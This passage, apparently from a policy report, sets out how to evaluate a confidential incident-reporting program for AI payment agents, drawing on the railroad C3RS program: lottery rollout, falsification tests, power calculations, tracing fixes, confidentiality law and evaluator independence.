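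The C3RS evaluators finished their evaluation plan in 2006, before the first site started, but left important choices open. They picked outcomes after studying the reports, the fixes and the interviews. They compared rates before and after the program's start, its first fixes, and any date when interviewees said safety had improved. Each extra date or outcome gave them another chance to find an improvement by luck.

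Their approach was reasonable, since nobody can know before launch which faults people will report. The evaluator of the AI program can handle this by adding to the register as the program runs. Whenever the program issues a fix, and before looking at any later counts, the evaluator records which type of mistake should become rarer, at which companies and by when.

Plans also change for innocent reasons. Multer and colleagues reworded their evaluation questions for their 2024 study of C3RS and printed the originals in an appendix. Evaluators of an AI reporting program could easily do the same.

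### Falsification tests

The register should include *falsification tests*, which check for an effect where the program should not have one. If the analysis finds one, something is wrong with the comparison.

One kind uses an outcome that the program should not affect. The companies' human staff also make payments, and the same software can count their mistakes. Suppose that, compared with companies outside the program, members' agents make 25% fewer wrong payments and members' human staff make 20% fewer. Members have probably improved their payment checks in general, and the program may have contributed little, unless a report about an agent prompted the new checks.

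The other kind of test uses a false start date, as in the check for parallel trends. Here the false date is month 7 of the baseline year. If future members already seem to improve by 15% compared with the others after that date, a 15% improvement after the real launch is weak evidence that the program worked. Passing either kind of test is reassuring only if the data are precise enough to reveal a difference.

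The C3RS evaluators similarly looked for changes at times other than the program's start, then asked managers and review teams for the likely cause. This is a good way to find confounds, but people can nearly always think of a cause for a change they have already seen.

### Launch by lottery

On launch day, the agency publicly draws lots to decide which half of the 48 companies that use agents will join immediately. The other half join 18 months later. This stepped rollout has only two steps, so half the companies stay outside the program long enough to measure an effect that grows over time.

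All five developers join on the first day, because five are too few to randomise. Their repairs reach both groups in the lottery, and urgent warnings go to everyone, so the comparison measures only the added benefit of membership.

The agency should work out in advance how large a reduction the study can detect. Suppose each company has 40 wrong payments a year, or 960 in each half of the lottery. The evaluator compares the baseline year with months 7 to 18 after launch, to allow six months for the first fixes. If the mistakes are independent, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a 17% reduction. If mistakes cluster enough to give the counts four times the Poisson variance, the reduction has to be about 32% for the same chance of detection. A reporting program may well reduce mistakes by less than that, so the agency should try to recruit more companies or choose a more common type of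 mistake.

The evaluator also needs to know who heard about the program. In a recent C3RS pilot at a large freight railroad, the introductory training took place over two days, between jobs, and the Federal Railroad Administration found that employees who were away missed it completely.

### Every quarter

Each quarter the evaluator collects:

- wrong payments, distinct faults and total payments, by company and model version
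- the number of reports, and how many contain enough detail to work out a cause
- the fixes that companies have agreed, installed and tested
- a random sample of payments, which an auditor checks by hand to see what share of mistakes the software catches
- the dates of each company's other safety changes
- the lessons that waiting companies have already heard from members
- the hours that staff spend on the program

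Somebody has to decide whether two wrong payments came from the same fault. Abraham and colleagues found that statistical models alone were inadequate for judging AI risks, and recommended panels of experts who use the models as one input. Here a panel could do the narrower job of grouping mistakes by the fault that caused them, without knowing which companies are members of the reporting program.

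The agency can publish overall counts each quarter, but it should not publish a comparison of the two groups. If the evaluator tested for an effect after each of the first five quarters and stopped at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive would rise from 5% to about 14%. People can also give early figures more authority than they deserve. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post about deepfake fraud that was presented in a *Guardian* headline four days later as the finding of a "study".

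### When to judge

The main analysis takes place 18 months after launch, on a date the evaluator cannot change. A year would probably be too early. The freight railroad's pilot was originally planned to last 12 months, and members of its review teams suspected that this made employees less willing to trust it, because the railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year.

Suppose the agency has registered 15% as the smallest reduction worth having. If the whole 95% interval for the rate ratio is below 1, membership probably helped. If the whole interval is above 0.85, any benefit is too small to matter. Otherwise, the study is inconclusive. If mistakes are heavily clustered, even a useless program would get a clear negative result only about a quarter of the time, so the agency has to decide beforehand what it will do if the study is inconclusive. Mengesha and colleagues sensibly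 treat declining to draw a conclusion as a valid finding.

The remaining companies join after the main analysis, and logging continues for at least another year. If these companies then improve as the first group did, the case for the program is stronger.

### What the plan covers and what it misses

| Problem | What the plan does about it | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Members record more mistakes after joining | Software counts the mistakes, and auditors check the software | Well |
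| Agents issue more or fewer payments | Evaluator uses mistakes per 100,000 payments | Well |
| A definition changes | Registered definition; evaluator applies old and new rules side by side | Well |
| A long-run trend, a new model or a new law | Waiting companies experience it too | Well, if it reaches both groups together |
| An unusually bad year before launch | Lottery makes bad luck equally likely in both groups | Well |
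| Another reform at only some companies | Lottery, and a record of other safety changes | Partly |
| One fault causes many mistakes | Evaluator counts faults and widens the intervals | Partly |
| Lessons reach companies still waiting | Evaluator asks what they have heard | Measured but not removed |
| The evaluation itself changes behaviour | Both groups get the same feedback on their logs | Partly |
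| Developers' repairs help everyone | No comparison group; only tracing individual reports | Poorly |
| Developers make other reforms in the same months | **Nothing** | Not at all |
| Companies that volunteer differ from those that refuse | **Nothing** | Not at all |
| Catastrophes are too rare to count | **Nothing** | Not at all |

The last two gaps also affected C3RS. Its organisers spent several years recruiting railroads and signed up four. They failed to recruit three others, and nobody knows how the program would have worked there.

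### Following a report to a fix

Statistics can show that members made fewer mistakes, but the evaluator has to follow individual reports to see how the program could have prevented those mistakes. Following reports also provides the only evidence available on the five developers.

The C3RS evaluators began with a *theory of change*, a diagram of the steps by which a program is supposed to produce its results. Their diagram had 22 numbered boxes, running from telling workers about the program, through reporting, analysis and fixes, to safer railroads and new federal policy. They could not measure every box, but they refused to trust an apparent benefit if the steps that should have produced it had not happened. The diagram also helped them tell whether an idea was bad or a site had carried out a good idea badly.

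The evaluators then matched fixes to the outcomes they should affect. For example, one site required retraining for crews who had not worked in a yard for six months, which should reduce derailments. Three sites reformatted the bulletins that tell crews about speed restrictions, and another gave crews a clip to keep this paperwork in view. But the evaluators had no reliable measure of speeding, so they could trace those reports to fixes but couldn't tell whether the fixes reduced speeding.

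The sites' records were the weakest part. Sites kept them in several places and did not write down every local fix. The entries often did not show whether a fix had been made or only recommended, who was responsible, or when it was finished. Ranney and colleagues had to fill the gaps from interviews, newsletters and presentations. They found little evidence that any site had checked whether its fixes worked, although *Developing an effective corrective action process* (Multer, Ranney and colleagues, 2013) had included monitoring among the railroads' tasks.

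In 2024 Multer and colleagues still listed documenting and tracking fixes among the program's weaknesses. Of the fixes that railroads did record, they classed 43.5% as administrative or organisational, 27.2% as symbolic (usually signs and warnings), 15.5% as engineering and 13.8% as behavioural. Most of these fixes probably work only if people notice and follow them, so the number completed is a poor measure of safety.

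The AI program should open a record for every fault, listing the month it was first reported, who is responsible for the fix, how to test the fix and when each company installed it. The record should also say whether the company already knew about the fault. The C3RS evaluators concluded that railroads would not otherwise have known about events that employees reported only to the program, but a manager might have found some of those events another way.

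Suppose an agent pays an invoice twice when the bank's confirmation arrives late. Testers recreate the situation 200 times, and the agent pays twice in 12 of them (6%). After the fix, it pays twice in none of 200 attempts, which suggests the true rate is below about 1.5%. The evaluator then checks the live logs for the same fault, because the agent may behave differently in real work.

Live logs alone are not enough to tell whether a fix for a rare fault worked. A fault that appears twice a year on average has a 61% chance of not appearing in the next three months, even if the fix did nothing.

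Tracing can also show that a statistical result is too good to be true. Suppose the faults that the program fixed caused 144 of the members' 960 wrong payments in the baseline year, or 15%. If the lottery suggests a 35% reduction, those fixes can explain less than half of it, even if every one worked perfectly. The rest must have come from something else, such as greater care, fixes that nobody recorded or chance. (A fix could prevent more than its baseline share if the fault was spreading.)

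### Confidentiality and the law on statistics

The evaluator needs to know which company a report came from and roughly when in order to trace it, but the program's staff want to delete that sort of detail to protect the person who wrote it.

C3RS tried two solutions. At first, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics received the reports and protected them under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA). The law covers information that people or organisations give to a federal agency that has promised to use it only for statistics. The agency cannot release identifiable data for regulation, law enforcement or lawsuits without the consent of those who provided it, and an employee who deliberately discloses it can go to prison.

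Because of this protection, the Bureau could keep the original information and reanalyse it later. It could also leave some location details in the records it posted to railroads each month on a secure laptop.

NASA took over the program, removed identifying details case by case, and destroyed the original reports. It had considered CIPSEA but decided that the law would restrict the sharing of safety lessons too much. It also doubted that voluntary reports counted as "statistical" data. Multer and colleagues evaluated the program without access to the original reports.

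An AI program could probably use CIPSEA for part of its data. Monthly counts of payments and mistakes are plainly statistics, but NASA's doubt applies just as strongly to reports about AI, because warning a company about a particular fault is hardly a statistical purpose. The program could send its logs to a federal statistical agency and its reports to a body like NASA. A private organisation could not offer CIPSEA's protection on its own. The law would probably not cover a company's own copy of its logs, so a court might still order the company to produce them.

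Each report would include a company code, a fault code and a month so that the two sets of data could be linked. The program would delete the reporter's name after a follow-up interview, and the statistical agency would keep the list that matches codes to companies. The program would have to explain this to staff before they report, because changing the terms later could destroy their trust. One C3RS site left the program partly over concerns about the new body that would receive its reports and about plans for a shared industry database.

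Codes don't protect people at a small company, where perhaps three employees supervise the agents. The Federal Railroad Administration's *C3RS Demonstration with SLSI* (2024) describes a model for very small railroads, in which an outside institute analyses events and sends its findings to all participating railroads in a newsletter. Small companies that use AI could share an analyst in the same way.

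With only five developers, replacing names with codes won't conceal their identities either. If the agency publishes a total for two of them, each can subtract its own count to learn the other's. Developers would have to consent to publication, or the evaluator would have to keep their figures confidential.

### Who should evaluate, and what it changes

The evaluator should not work for the companies, a regulator or the body that runs the program. Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid asking for incident reports that could make them look bad, and a regulator that evaluated its own program would face a similar temptation.

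C3RS was only partly independent in this sense. The Federal Railroad Administration paid for both the program and its evaluation. The Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, supplied the evaluators, and a separate team there helped run the program in its early years. That team and the railroads reviewed drafts of the evaluation, though Volpe kept the final say. An outside statistician also checked the main analyses. For the 2024 evaluation, someone at the Administration supplied the comparison of accidents at participating and other railroads.

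The railroads also required the evaluators to disguise the sites and dates in the final report, so outsiders cannot easily check the results against public accident records. An AI evaluator's contract should guarantee the right to publish. Companies could have 30 days to point out trade secrets, but they should not be able to veto publication. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could confirm that a developer's fix is in place without revealing how it works.

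A separate auditor can check how well the program is run, but such an audit does not estimate how many accidents the program prevented. For example, the GAO found that the analysis of C3RS data followed leading practice but that communication of safety information to the industry did not.

Evaluators also influence the programs they study. The C3RS evaluators briefed each site on its fixes and results, and admitted that the sites did not otherwise have this information. The briefings made up for one of the program's main weaknesses, so a railroad that adopted C3RS without such an evaluator might benefit less than the pilot sites did.

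A company waiting to join the AI program may start to reduce its wrong payments once it sees its monthly count. Giving members and waiting companies the same figures keeps the comparison fair, but the study then measures only what the program adds to good logs. If the evaluators also advise members on how to run the program, that advice becomes part of what the study tests, and later members should get it too.

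The evaluator should record costs from the start. Interviewees told the C3RS evaluators that review team meetings were a significant cost, but nobody collected complete figures, and the cost of one fix could be spread across several departments. If the 24 AI members each spend $50,000 a year and the program prevents 20% of their 960 wrong payments, preventing each mistake costs $6,250. That is poor value if the typical mistake is a $40 refund, unless the same lessons also prevent much larger losses.

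### Whether an urgent program can wait

Developers can start reporting as soon as they have signed an agreement, without waiting for a 12-month baseline. The plan has no usable comparison group for them, so a delay would gain little. After a year like 2026, many people would also object to spending 12 months on a baseline while agents go on causing harm, and that objection is strongest for developers.

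The other companies can collect baseline data without delaying the program if they start logging early enough. Organisers first discussed a close call program with US railroads at a workshop in April 2003. The model agreement took two years to negotiate, and the first site started in February 2007. An AI program might move faster, but its organisers will still need months to settle who receives the reports and what protection reporters get. Companies can install the logging software during those months.

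If a disaster forces the agency to launch immediately, it should drop the baseline and keep the lottery. Companies differ so much in how many mistakes their agents make that a comparison without a baseline is less precise, but the lottery still prevents bias in deciding who joins first. If membership would prevent 20% of mistakes from the first day, the 24 companies that wait 18 months will make 288 wrong payments they could have avoided. That is tolerable when companies can refund the payments, but if the agents were giving medical advice, the agency should enrol everyone as fast as it could and accept that it will know less about whether the program works.
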